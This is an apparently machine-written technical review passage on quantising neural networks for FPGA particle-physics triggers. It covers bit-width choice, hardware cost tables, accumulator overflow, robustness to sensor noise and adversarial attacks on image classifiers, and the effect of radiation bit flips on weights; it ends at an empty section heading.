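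Measuring small accuracy differences between bit widths also requires repeated training runs. In *Integer Quantization of Graph Neural Networks for Real-Time FPGA Track Finding* (2026), accuracy varied by about one percentage point between runs that differed only in their random seed. With a single run at each precision, a 6-bit network could easily score higher than an 8-bit one by chance.

### One width for the network or one for each weight

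The simplest design uses the same bit width everywhere, but inputs, weights and activations often need different ranges. Govorkova and colleagues tested several widths for their pulse encoder and chose 16-bit inputs with a step of 1/128 and 10-bit weights with a step of 1/64. The activations also have 10 bits but cover larger values, so their step is 1/8. The decoder keeps full precision because it never runs on the FPGA.

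Several libraries let engineers set or search for these widths during training. QKeras extends Keras by replacing each ordinary layer with a quantised one, and its AutoQKeras tool searches for a good width for each layer. Brevitas is a similar library for PyTorch, and engineers export its networks to hls4ml in the QONNX file format. *PQuantML* (2026) describes a newer tool that can assign a width to a layer, a channel or a single weight. hls4ml takes the number formats from the trained model if the network was trained with QAT, while for PTQ the user sets them in a configuration file.

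High-granularity quantisation (HGQ) learns a separate width for each weight and activation. Sun, Årrestad and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Automatic Mixed Precision Quantization for Neural Networks On-Chip*, make the number of fractional bits f trainable. One more fractional bit halves the largest rounding error, so they treat the error δ as proportional to 2^(−f). The derivative of δ with respect to f is then −ln 2 × δ, which HGQ uses as its substitute gradient. The training loss also includes a charge for hardware:

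loss = task loss + β × EBOPs + γ × (sum of bit widths)

Effective bit operations (EBOPs) are the sum, over all multiplications, of the product of the two operands' bit widths. A weight's width includes only the bits from its first to its last non-zero bit, so a weight of 0.5 counts as one bit even in an 8-bit format. A larger β gives a smaller circuit, and a weight whose width falls to zero disappears from the network.

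The same group compared HGQ with earlier designs for jet tagging, in which a network sorts sprays of particles into five classes. Multiplier blocks, also called DSPs, are ready-made arithmetic units on the FPGA.

| Jet-tagging network | Accuracy | Latency | Multiplier blocks | Lookup tables | Flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded after training | 74.4% | 45 ns | 1,826 | 48,321 | 20,132 |
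| QAT, 6 bits throughout | 74.8% | 55 ns | 124 | 39,782 | 8,128 |
| QAT, AutoQKeras widths | 72.3% | 55 ns | 66 | 9,149 | 1,781 |
| HGQ, one width per weight | 75.0% | 20 ns | 5 | 1,540 | 370 |

Sun, Årrestad and colleagues found that one multiplier block is equivalent to roughly 55 lookup tables. By that measure, the HGQ network uses about 4% as much logic as the 6-bit one and is slightly more accurate. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bit width, because HGQ also removes weights and this network trained for up to 300,000 epochs. A shorter run of 5,000 epochs still gave 74.2% accuracy with 678 lookup tables and no multiplier blocks.

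HGQ achieves these savings by fitting the circuit to one set of weights. A chip like ECON-T, whose weights must change after installation to adapt to sensor drift, cannot get the full savings, because retraining might give a large value to a weight that was assigned only one bit or none.

### How bits become logic, registers and power

A circuit can multiply by a constant using only shifts and additions. The weight 0.70 from the background example is the integer 90 in 8 bits, and 90x = 64x + 16x + 8x + 2x, which takes three additions. In 4 bits it is 6, and 6x = 4x + 2x, which takes one addition. Shifts need only wiring, so the additions use nearly all the hardware.

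How hls4ml builds the multiplications depends on a setting called the strategy. Schulte and colleagues describe three:

- The latency strategy builds each weight into its own multiplier as a constant.
- The resource strategy keeps the weights in memory blocks and reuses the multipliers. With a reuse factor of 4, it needs a quarter as many multipliers but accepts a new input only every fourth clock cycle.
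- The distributed-arithmetic strategy replaces all the multipliers with shared additions, using a library called da4ml.

The choice of strategy also changes what radiation can damage. With the resource strategy, a particle can flip a weight bit in memory. With the other two, the weights are part of the circuit, so on an FPGA with SRAM configuration a particle can alter them by flipping configuration bits. The number of bits per weight is then only an indirect measure of the exposed area.

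Sun, Que and colleagues (2025), in *da4ml*, give a small example of shared additions, a 4 × 4 matrix from video compression. Its outputs are

y₀ = x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃

y₁ = 2x₀ + x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃

y₂ = x₀ − x₁ − x₂ + x₃

y₃ = x₀ − 2x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃

Calculating each row separately takes 12 additions or subtractions. The shared version first computes a = x₀ + x₃, b = x₁ + x₂, c = x₀ − x₃ and d = x₁ − x₂. The outputs are then a + b, 2c + d, a − b and c − 2d, which makes 8 operations in total. The da4ml library automatically searches for such repeated pairs, including pairs that differ by a shift. Sharing gives exactly the same outputs, so it doesn't change the network's accuracy or its response to noisy inputs. But sharing could change the effect of hardware faults, because an error in a shared operation reaches every output that uses its result.

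Sun, Que and colleagues also measured random matrices of the same size with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, keeping all inputs at 8 bits. This comparison shows clearly how much hardware each weight bit requires. The da4ml rows use a setting that allows slightly longer chains of additions to save logic.

| Matrix and method | Weight bits | Lookup tables | Multiplier blocks | Flip-flops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
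| 16 × 16, latency strategy | 8 | 4,319 | 212 | 2,301 | 3.05 ns |
| 16 × 16, latency strategy | 4 | 4,538 | 0 | 1,585 | 1.88 ns |
| 16 × 16, da4ml | 8 | 4,545 | 0 | 1,618 | 2.66 ns |
| 16 × 16, da4ml | 4 | 2,268 | 0 | 745 | 2.34 ns |
| 64 × 64, latency strategy | 8 | 70,821 | 2,897 | 18,969 | 5.63 ns |
| 64 × 64, latency strategy | 4 | 47,274 | 0 | 14,652 | 3.10 ns |
| 64 × 64, da4ml | 8 | 63,852 | 0 | 20,509 | 4.91 ns |
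| 64 × 64, da4ml | 4 | 26,715 | 0 | 6,026 | 4.18 ns |

For the 16 × 16 matrix under the latency strategy, the number of lookup tables rises slightly when the weights shrink from 8 to 4 bits, because the compiler puts much of the 8-bit arithmetic into multiplier blocks but moves the 4-bit arithmetic into lookup tables. Total hardware use still falls, from about 16,000 to 4,500 lookup tables if each multiplier block counts as 55. With da4ml, which uses no multiplier blocks, halving the weight bits divides the number of lookup tables by 2.0 for the smaller matrix and 2.4 for the larger. These random matrices contain no zeros or small weights, so a trained network of the same size would usually need less hardware.

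da4ml helps less when HGQ has already compressed the network. It cuts lookup-table use by about 10% in the jet tagger and about 25% in a network that recognises house numbers, and it removes all the multiplier blocks from both. CMS uses da4ml for AXOL1TL, a network in its trigger that detects unusual collisions.

For complete networks, the last small gains in accuracy require much more hardware. In tests by Schulte and colleagues, a jet tagger with 75.9% accuracy used 2,891 lookup tables and took 12.1 nanoseconds. One with 76.9% accuracy used 11,978 lookup tables, about four times as many, and took 23.4 nanoseconds.

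Clock frequency can affect the number of flip-flops more than precision does. When Sun, Que and colleagues raised the target clock for their 76.9% jet tagger from 200 MHz to 1 GHz, the number of flip-flops rose from 1,502 to 19,056, because the compiler split the calculation into many more stages. The number of lookup tables hardly changed, and the total latency rose from 18.9 to 44.1 nanoseconds. The faster design would therefore expose almost 13 times as many data bits to radiation. The slower design is better for a trigger that receives data at 40 MHz.

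The supporting logic also takes up space. *Development of a real-time FPGA-based CNN trigger operating on full-granularity calorimeter images* (2026) reports that an 8-bit image network used 8.9% of the FPGA's lookup tables and 10.7% of its memory blocks. The full demonstrator, which did not include the receivers for the optical links, used 10.2% and 19.6%, so almost half of its memory use came from outside the network.

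Power is harder to assign to individual bits. Part of it comes from switching gates, and that part falls with fewer gates, a slower clock or data that change less often. The rest is leakage, which continues even when nothing switches. The hls4ml benchmark tables list no power figures for different precisions, so engineers need to estimate power from the finished layout with realistic data. For the network filter in the smart-pixel detector chip, Schulte and colleagues report less than 1 microwatt of digital power per pixel.

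Changing the network's structure can save as much area as removing bits. For a related smart-pixel network that estimates a particle's position and angle, the same group estimated that replacing two-dimensional filters with one-dimensional ones would reduce the area from 0.81 mm² to 0.39 mm², with comparable performance.

### Overflow in the accumulator

The accumulator, which holds the running sum of a neuron's products, needs more bits than the weights or the inputs. Multiplying an 8-bit weight by an 8-bit input gives up to 16 bits, and adding 64 such products can require 6 more, for a total of 22 bits. If the accumulator has too few bits for the result, it overflows.

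A circuit can handle overflow by saturating (clipping the result to the nearest end of the range) or by wrapping around to the opposite end. Suppose the 8-bit neuron from the background, with a weighted sum of 1.070, had an accumulator that covers only −1 to 1. Saturation would give about 1, while wrapping would give 1.070 − 2 = −0.930, which a ReLU would turn into zero.

Saturation takes extra logic and time, although it looks safer. Sun, Årrestad and colleagues therefore avoid it by choosing ranges wide enough to prevent overflow. *Spiking neural networks for streaming qubit readout* (2026) warns that rounding and saturation in the accumulator can significantly slow an FPGA network, in an application where each update must finish within 100 nanoseconds. *Hybrid neural denoising for resource-efficient near- and sub-threshold radio triggering* (2026) does use saturation, with 14-bit numbers,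 in a network that removes noise from radio signals.

When an accumulator wraps, overflows along the way cancel out if the final sum fits in the range. With a range of −1 to 1, for example, adding 0.8 and 0.6 gives 1.4, which wraps to −0.6. Subtracting 0.7 then gives −1.3, which wraps to the correct answer, 0.7. A saturating accumulator would stop at about 1 after the second term and end at about 0.3. A designer who uses wrapping therefore only needs to ensure that the final sum fits in the range.

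That guarantee can fail when something disturbs the network. HGQ sets the range of each activation from the largest and smallest values in a calibration set. If the largest value is 6.3, a signed format covering −8 to 8 is enough. But if noise raises the value to 8.2, it wraps to −7.8. Sun, Årrestad and colleagues recommend adding a margin for unusual inputs. One extra bit would double the range. Engineers who expect noisy data should include it in the calibration set.

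Recent versions of hls4ml can calculate the required accumulator widths from the ranges of the inputs and the actual weights, which prevents overflow without wasting bits. But the calculation holds only for those weights. If the chip keeps its weights in rewritable memory, a bit flip or a new set of weights can push a sum beyond the accumulator's range, so the designer should size the accumulator for the largest weights the format allows.

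### Why robustness tests need bit-accurate software

A robustness test may need millions of inputs and thousands of simulated faults, far too many for a detailed circuit simulation, so engineers run most tests in software. In the example above, ordinary floating-point software would give 8.2 where the circuit produces −7.8, making the network look robust to noise that reverses the sign of an activation in the circuit. Bit-accurate emulation avoids this by reproducing every rounding and overflow.

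For a network built with hls4ml, the emulation is the generated C++ code, compiled as an ordinary program. Baldi and colleagues explain that this code needs no external software, so CMS can compile each network as a separate library and run several versions side by side in its software framework, CMSSW. Physicists also use the emulation to compare simulated collisions with real data.

The emulation must include every approximation in the circuit. For example, hls4ml stores the outputs of functions such as the sigmoid in a table, and drops the lowest bits of the input if the table is too small. A floating-point emulation can also differ slightly from the circuit when numbers are very wide, because 32-bit floating point represents every integer exactly only up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million.

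Even with the right number formats, the circuit must still be checked against the software, as *Quantum Data Processing Unit for Neutral-Atom Quantum Computers* (2026) notes for its own 12-bit networks. The calorimeter trigger team compared the outputs for each event at four stages: the trained QKeras model, the C++ program, a simulation of the digital circuit, and the FPGA board. Including noisy and extreme inputs in this comparison would also test the overflow behaviour, which clean data may never trigger.

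Once the outputs match, a flip in a stored weight is easy to emulate by changing that bit in the software. Testing a fault in an adder or in the FPGA's wiring requires a circuit simulation, deliberate changes to the configuration memory, or a particle beam, because the C++ program contains the arithmetic but not the physical circuit.

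## How rounding changes the response to noisy inputs

A chip rounds its input when a converter turns the sensor's signal into a number, and it rounds the activations after each layer. The designer has already rounded the weights. All three roundings affect how much input noise changes the output.

### Choosing the input precision from the noise floor

Every sensor has a noise floor, the random variation in its readings when the signal is constant. If this variation has standard deviation σ, input quantisation steps much finer than σ mostly record noise, while steps much coarser than σ discard information from the sensor.

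To compare the two, engineers usually treat the rounding error as a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, where Δ is the step size. AskariHemmat, Jeddi and colleagues (2024), in *QGen*, use this model for rounded weights. It also works for inputs if the signal varies over many steps. The variance is the average squared error:

(1/Δ) × ∫ e² de = Δ²/12, with e running from −Δ/2 to Δ/2

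In this model the rounding error is uncorrelated with the sensor noise, so the total variance is σ² + Δ²/12. If σ is half a step, the sensor noise variance is Δ²/4 and rounding raises the total variance by a third. The table applies the formula to a sensor with 55 electrons of noise, like the pixel chip in the background section, and an assumed range of 7,040 electrons.

| Input bits | Step size | σ in steps | Increase in variance | Increase in standard deviation |
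|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 220 electrons | 0.25 | 133% | 53% |
| 6 | 110 electrons | 0.5 | 33% | 15% |
| 7 | 55 electrons | 1 | 8% | 4% |
| 8 | 27.5 electrons | 2 | 2% | 1% |

Six or seven bits would be enough for this sensor, since the eighth bit reduces the spread by only about 3%. In a format like ECON-T's, the step grows with the energy, so engineers need to repeat the comparison at several energies.

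Some noise is useful because it stops the rounding error from becoming a fixed bias. Suppose the true signal lies 0.3Δ above a value the format can represent. Without noise, every reading rounds down, and averaging leaves the error at 0.3Δ. With Gaussian noise of σ = Δ/2, some readings round up, and the average of many is within about 0.002Δ of the true signal. A trigger processes each collision only once, but a network that adds up neighbouring channels gets part of the same benefit, because the rounding errors differ from channel to channel.

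### When rounding absorbs a disturbance

Rounding can remove small noise or amplify it, depending on how close the signal is to a rounding threshold. With a step of 0.25, a signal of 0.50 that noise shifts to 0.55 still rounds to 0.50. But a signal of 0.36 that shifts to 0.41 crosses the threshold at 0.375, so the stored value changes from 0.25 to 0.50.

Take a signal that is equally likely to lie anywhere within a step, and a disturbance n smaller than Δ. The disturbance carries the signal across a threshold with probability |n|/Δ, and the stored value then changes by Δ. The mean squared change is therefore

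(|n|/Δ) × Δ² = Δ|n|

which is larger than n², the squared change without rounding. With Δ = 0.25 and n = 0.05, one signal in five crosses a threshold, and the mean squared change is 0.0125 instead of 0.0025. The average size of the change is still 0.05, but rounding concentrates it in a few large jumps.

When a disturbance n is larger than the step Δ, the mean squared change is n² + r(Δ − r), where r is the remainder after dividing |n| by Δ. The extra term never exceeds Δ²/4, so the relative effect of rounding shrinks as the disturbance grows. With n = 0.55, rounding increases the mean squared change by 3%.

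The outcome is different when signals cluster at particular values. This table uses the same step and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05.

| Clean signal | Chance of crossing a threshold | Mean squared change without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.50 | 1.2% | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| Spread evenly over a step | 16% | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| Exactly 0.37 | 46% | 0.0025 | 0.0288 |

Rounding does absorb noise when the clean signal is far from a threshold. In empty detector pixels, for example, the true signal is zero, which is a stored value. But a finer input step brings the thresholds closer to zero, so rounding absorbs less noise. If σ is half a step, as for the 6-bit sensor above, the nearest threshold is one standard deviation away and noise changes the reading of about 32% of empty pixels.

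Clipping also absorbs disturbances. In the 4-bit format from the background section, whose largest value is 0.875, a signal of 1.10 is stored as 0.875 with or without a disturbance of 0.05. A faulty pixel that reads 10 is also stored as 0.875, which limits the harm it can do. This works only if the circuit saturates instead of wrapping around. Clipping also removes real differences between large signals, so it helps only if the network doesn't need those differences.

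### How a disturbance grows or dies out in the layers

A layer's gain, or Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. For a layer of weighted sums, the gain equals the largest singular value of the weight matrix, as Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020) note in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*. A ReLU has a gain of at most 1. The gain of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' gains. Lin, Gan and Han (2019) use this bound in *Defensive Quantization* to explain why small input errors can become large ones.

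A layer that computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ has a gain of √2. Six such layers without activation functions multiply a disturbance by 8, so 0.05 becomes 0.4. Halving every weight lowers each layer's gain to 0.71 and the final disturbance to about 0.006. The signal shrinks by the same factor, so smaller weights alone do not make the network more robust. Robustness requires the disturbance to be small compared with the difference between outputs that the task needs to tell apart.

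Random noise usually grows less than this bound suggests, because it rarely points in the direction that a layer amplifies most. If each input has independent noise of variance σ², the noise in a neuron's sum has variance σ² × (w₁² + w₂² + …). Rounding the weights can raise or lower this variance. The neuron in the background section has weights 0.70, −0.45 and 0.30, whose squares sum to 0.7825. In 4 bits the weights become 0.75, −0.50 and 0.25, and the sum rises to 0.875, so the neuron passes on about 6% more noise, measured by standard deviation. If the first two weights had rounded towards zero, it would have passed on less noise than the original.

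Rounding the activations is harder to include in the bound because rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant. Two almost equal values on either side of a threshold are rounded to values a full step Δ apart. If a clean and a noisy activation differ by d, a layer with gain g followed by rounding can leave them up to gd + Δ apart. The limits below apply this rule repeatedly to a single value passing from layer to layer.

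| Gain of each layer | Largest possible difference after many layers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2Δ |
| 0.8 | 5Δ |
| 1 | Grows by up to one step per layer |
| 1.4 | Grows exponentially |

A gain below 1 keeps a disturbance small but may not remove it. The disturbance disappears if every activation in some layer rounds to the same value in the clean and noisy runs and no connection bypasses that layer, because every later layer then receives identical data.

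These gains also scale the rounding errors. Alizadeh and colleagues show that, to first order, the worst possible effect on the output is the largest rounding error multiplied by the sum of the absolute gradients. For the neuron above with an input step of 0.25, this is 0.125 × 1.45, or 0.18. The typical effect is about 0.06, because the three errors rarely all shift the output in the same direction.

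### What Defensive Quantization found

Lin and colleagues tested these ideas with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the input calculated to cause a mistake. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes how the loss changes with each pixel and shifts every pixel's value by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss.

They used an image classifier called Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and quantised only the activations. They also trained versions with a penalty that pushes the singular values of each weight matrix towards 1:

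loss = task loss + (β/2) × Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where W is a layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under an FGSM attack that moves each pixel by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The penalty columns use β = 0.001.

| Activation bits | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | With penalty, clean | With penalty, attacked |
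|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

With ordinary training, low precision made the network much easier to fool. Even the 5-bit version lost 9 percentage points under attack, although its clean accuracy had hardly changed. With the penalty, the quantised versions scored 0.7 to 2.7 points higher than full precision, with no steady trend across bit widths. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which raised the full-precision score by 9.8 points.

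The paper also measured how far attacks moved the activations after the first layer. Rounding to 3 bits reduced the relative change for attacks of up to about 3 on the pixel scale and increased it for stronger ones. In the calculation for evenly spread signals, rounding amplifies small disturbances most. The results probably differ because these activations were not evenly spread. They ran from 0 to 6, so eight levels would be about 0.86 apart, and every activation below 0.43 would round to zero. Rounding removes a small disturbance to such an activation, but a larger one can push it past 0.43.

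Rounding the input image did not help either. In the same paper, reducing the colours to 5 bits and smoothing the image lowered accuracy under the FGSM attack of size 8 from 39% to 35% on CIFAR-10, and from 42% to 34% on photographs of house numbers. The smoothing may account for part of this loss.

Random noise did much less harm than the attacks. Uniform noise of up to 8 per pixel reduced the ordinary full-precision network's accuracy only from 95% to 91%. At up to 16 per pixel, that network was 77% accurate, while one with 1-bit activations and the penalty was 84% accurate. The higher accuracy is encouraging for noisy sensors, but Lin and colleagues did not test random noise on a full-precision network with the penalty, so the penalty alone may explain the difference.

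### Measurements with ordinary noise and blur

Since then, several groups have tested quantised networks on images with ordinary defects such as noise, blur and fog. *RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared bit widths using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It applied 15 kinds of corruption at five severity levels, and also measured how often the predicted class changed between consecutive frames of slowly changing image sequences. These are its results for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, using DoReFa, one of the three QAT methods it tested.

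| Bits | Clean accuracy | Mean accuracy on corrupted images | Class changes between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 71.1% | 32.8% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 31.7% | 10.6% |
| 6 | 71.2% | 31.8% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 70.6% | 30.9% | 15.2% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 23.3% | 28.3% |

The 4-bit network lost only half a percentage point of clean accuracy, but its prediction changed between frames about 1.5 times as often as at full precision. Crossing rounding thresholds would produce this effect, since a small change in the image would occasionally cause a large jump in the network's internal values. However, the test does not separate this effect from that of the rounded weights, which also shift the boundaries between classes.

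More recent tests at 8 bits give mixed results. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, applied PTQ to five sizes of YOLO12, a network that finds objects in photographs. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 30 (low) or 35 to 55 (medium) on the pixel scale. The table shows the share of its noise-free score that each network lost.

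| Network size | Low noise, 32-bit | Low noise, 8-bit | Medium noise, 32-bit | Medium noise, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 24.5% | 29.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |
| Small | 18.5% | 23.6% | 47.1% | 47.7% |
| Medium | 13.3% | 17.2% | 31.6% | 36.1% |
| Large | 12.0% | 18.4% | 29.7% | 30.0% |
| Extra-large | 11.1% | 12.5% | 27.2% | 34.7% |

The 8-bit networks lost a larger share of their score in every noise test, but they also started from lower scores. Under medium noise, the smallest network fell from 0.405 to 0.165 at full precision and from 0.333 to 0.131 in 8 bits. The 8-bit version scored lower with and without noise, but its absolute loss was smaller (0.20 against 0.24). Across all the networks, the 8-bit versions had larger absolute losses than the 32-bit ones in four of the five low-noise tests but only two of the five medium-noise tests. Whether quantisation appears to reduce robustness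 can therefore depend on whether the loss is relative or absolute. Under blur, neither precision consistently had the larger relative loss.

Karimov and colleagues also tried a calibration set in which half the images were degraded. For the extra-large network, this cut the loss under medium noise from 34.7% to 28.1%. But it made almost no difference in most other tests, and it increased the medium-sized network's loss under low noise from 17.2% to 22.0%. Noisy calibration data can prevent overflow in a circuit (see the previous section), but it doesn't reliably make a network more accurate on noisy inputs. Training with noise, covered later, is a more direct method.

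The broadest recent test, *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), applied 23 kinds of corruption to 26 networks that count people in photographs. It compared full precision with 8-bit PTQ on four datasets, giving 104 comparisons. Corruption increased the error by a smaller percentage at 8 bits in 60 comparisons and by a larger percentage in 44, a split that chance could easily produce. The typical difference between the two precisions was about 2 percentage points. For Gaussian noise it was about 6 points, which is small compared with the 82% increase in average error that the noise caused at full precision.

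Individual networks' errors could still change a lot. On one dataset, the smallest network's average error on clean images was 18.3 people at full precision and 18.2 in 8 bits, but its error on corrupted images rose from 41.9 to 52.4. Testing only on clean images would not have shown this increase.

Rounding only the weights can also make a network less tolerant of noise. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) stored the weights of DeiT-Small, an image-recognition transformer, in 4 bits and left the activations at full precision. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points on clean images, from 79.9% to 78.9%, and by 4.3 points under severe Gaussian noise, from 33.2% to 28.9%. The paper highlights the most difficult corruptions, so the average loss may be smaller. ResNet-50 lost just 0.15 points under impulse noise, but the model shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes. Most of its weights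 evidently kept their original precision, so this result is weak evidence about 4-bit networks.

AskariHemmat and colleagues report that quantised networks have a smaller "generalisation gap" on distorted images, which is the loss on test data minus the loss on training data. The gap can shrink simply because the network fits the training data less well. In their clean CIFAR-100 tests, 2-bit quantisation reduced the gap from 1.48 to 0.86, while test accuracy fell from 63.5% to 62.1%. A smaller gap therefore doesn't show that a network is more accurate on noisy data.

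### How vanishing gradients can fake robustness

Low-precision networks have often appeared more robust in adversarial tests. Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, varied the weight precision of a small digit-recognition network from 1 to 10 bits. More bits helped against very weak FGSM attacks, but fewer bits helped against stronger ones. They argue that coarse weights cannot place class boundaries as close to the data, so an attack must change an image more to cross them. They also warn that the strong results with ReLU activations might come from gradient masking, in which the attack fails because the gradient gives it no useful direction.

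Rounding can cause this directly because its derivative is zero, but an attacker can get around that with the straight-through estimator from QAT. A less obvious cause is the softmax function, which turns a classifier's output scores into probabilities. Suppose the correct class has a score of 120 and the only other class has a score of 0. The second class then has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁵³, which 32-bit floating point stores as zero. The loss appears flat, so a gradient attack has no gradient to follow, even if a small change to the image would reverse the scores.

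Dividing both scores by 60 gives 2 and 0. The network still chooses the same class for every image, but the second class now has a probability of 0.12 and the gradient is usable. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) used this kind of rescaling on networks with 1-bit weights. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeats small gradient steps and here changes each pixel by at most 8.

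| Network | Ordinary PGD | PGD with rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, 1-bit weights | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, 1-bit weights | 47.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, 1-bit weights and activations | 78.0% | 0.0% |

The 1-bit networks appeared robust only because the attack failed. Masking does not affect every low-precision network. Gupta and Ajanthan found none in ImageNet networks that had 1-bit weights in most layers but kept the first and last layers in floating point.

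Masking may be present if giving an attack more steps doesn't make it stronger, or if an attack calculated on a different network does more damage than one calculated on the network itself. Lin and colleagues found the second sign when they reproduced an earlier defence that used 2-bit activations with a tanh function. Accuracy was 71.0% under a direct attack but 61.6% under an attack transferred from another network. With ReLU-type activations, the direct attack was stronger, as it should be, and the 2-bit network was slightly less robust than the full-precision one.

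Results under transferred attacks also weaken the case for Defensive Quantization. Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for ordinary training do not support their claim that the method consistently improves accuracy under such attacks. With 1-bit activations and the penalty, accuracy under a transferred PGD attack of size 8 fell from 64% to 50%. Direct PGD reduced accuracy much further, to 4%, so these figures do not suggest masking. However, the gain against direct FGSM attacks did not extend to transferred ones.

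Rounding to 8 bits may not change how a network responds to noisy inputs. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) attacked networks that recognise imagined movements from electrical brain signals. One network's accuracy on clean data was 57.4% at full precision and after 8-bit PTQ or QAT. Under direct PGD attack, accuracy was 22.8% at full precision, 22.6% with PTQ and 22.5% with QAT. Attacks calculated on the full-precision network worked almost equally well on the 8-bit versions, so the 8-bit scores did not depend on rounding hiding gradients from the attack.

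Even a sound adversarial test is a poor substitute for testing with sensor noise. Xiao and colleagues found that a 2-bit ResNet-18 was more accurate than the full-precision version under a weak PGD attack (26.6% against 14.0%), but much less accurate on noisy and blurred images. When they counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack they tried, the scores fell to 5.6% and 1.3%. Detector noise is not optimised to make the network fail, so instrument designers need tests with realistic noise, such as those by Baldi and colleagues on ECON-T and the fusion camera network.

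## How precision changes the damage from flipped weight bits

Radiation flips weight bits regardless of what they represent, so the average damage depends on how the number format turns bits into values. Bacellar and colleagues derived formulas for this damage in several formats, measuring it as the squared error in one neuron's weighted sum. They assumed each bit flips independently with the same probability p, the bit error rate (BER).

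### The expected error for integer weights

Take a weight w that the chip stores as a B-bit integer in two's complement. Its bits have place values 1, 2, 4 and so on, except that the leading bit counts as −2^(B−1). Flipping a bit b adds its place value V if the bit was 0 and subtracts it if the bit was 1. The formula then follows in three steps:

- For one bit, the average change is p(1 − 2b)V and the variance of the change is p(1 − p)V².
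- The bits flip independently, so the averages and the variances add up over the weight. The place values sum to −1 and their squares sum to (4^B − 1)/3. The weight therefore changes by −p(1 + 2w) on average, with a variance of p(1 − p)(4^B − 1)/3.
- Each input x multiplies the change in its weight. The expected squared error of the sum is the variance of its change plus the square of its average change.

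If y is the correct sum and y′ is the sum with flipped bits, the result is

E[(y′ − y)²] = p(1 − p) × (4^B − 1)/3 × Σxᵢ² + p² × (Σxᵢ(1 + 2wᵢ))²

The part before the plus sign is the variance term, which measures how much the error varies from one random set of flips to another. It does not depend on the values of the weights. The part after the plus sign is the bias term, which measures a systematic shift. On average, flips turn w into (1 − 2p)w − p, which pulls large weights towards zero. At p = 1%, a weight of 90 becomes 88.2 on average.

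The 8-bit neuron from the background section stores the integers 90, −58 and 38 with a step size of 1/128. At a BER of 10⁻³, its variance term is 0.0070 and its bias term is only 0.000005. The square root of the total is 0.084, or about 8% of the correct output of 1.07. This error isn't typical, because none of the neuron's 24 weight bits flips in 97.6% of cases. In the other 2.4%, the root-mean-square error is about 0.54, half of the correct output.

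The bias term matters more in neurons with many inputs, because it grows with the square of the number of inputs if all the shifts have the same sign, while the variance term grows only in proportion to that number. For inputs of 1 and weights of 0.5, the two terms are equal at about 1,300 inputs for a BER of 10⁻³ and about 13,000 inputs for a BER of 10⁻⁴. Real layers mix positive and negative weights, so most of the shifts cancel and the variance term usually dominates.

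### Floating point and the one ruinous bit

A floating-point weight has a sign bit, an exponent and a mantissa, which holds the digits. Flipping a mantissa bit adds or subtracts a limited amount, as in an integer. Flipping exponent bit j multiplies or divides the weight by 2^(2^j). In the 32-bit format, which has eight exponent bits, this factor ranges from 2 to 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The table shows what each possible flip does to a weight of 0.70.

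| Flipped bit | Number of such bits | New weight | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | −0.70 | 1.40 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1 | 2.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Middle exponent bits | 6 | 0.175 or less | 0.53 to 0.70 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Mantissa | 23 | 0.575 to 0.95 | at most 0.25 |

In a 32-bit floating-point weight, only a flip in the highest exponent bit ruins the value. Flips in most of the other bits do less harm than a typical flip in a 4-bit fixed-point weight. Floating point is fragile because a network has so many weights, each with one of these bits. A digit-recognition network with 784 inputs, 256 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has about 203,000 weights, so at a BER of 10⁻⁵ an average of two would have that bit flipped. Bacellar and colleagues tested a network of this kind, and its accuracy collapsed at about that rate.

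A shorter exponent limits how much a flipped bit can multiply a weight, but the flip can still do harm. The common 16-bit format (FP16) has five exponent bits, and flipping the highest one turns a weight of 0.70 into about 46,000. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) reports tests that injected one fault per trial into large language models and found that a few exponent bits caused most of the damage in this format.

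Replacing floating-point weights with integers greatly reduces a network's vulnerability to single bit flips. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) found that 49% of a digit-recognition network's parameters were vulnerable to a single flip in floating point, compared with 0 to 2% with 8-bit or 1-bit weights.

### Flips in a shared scale or zero-point

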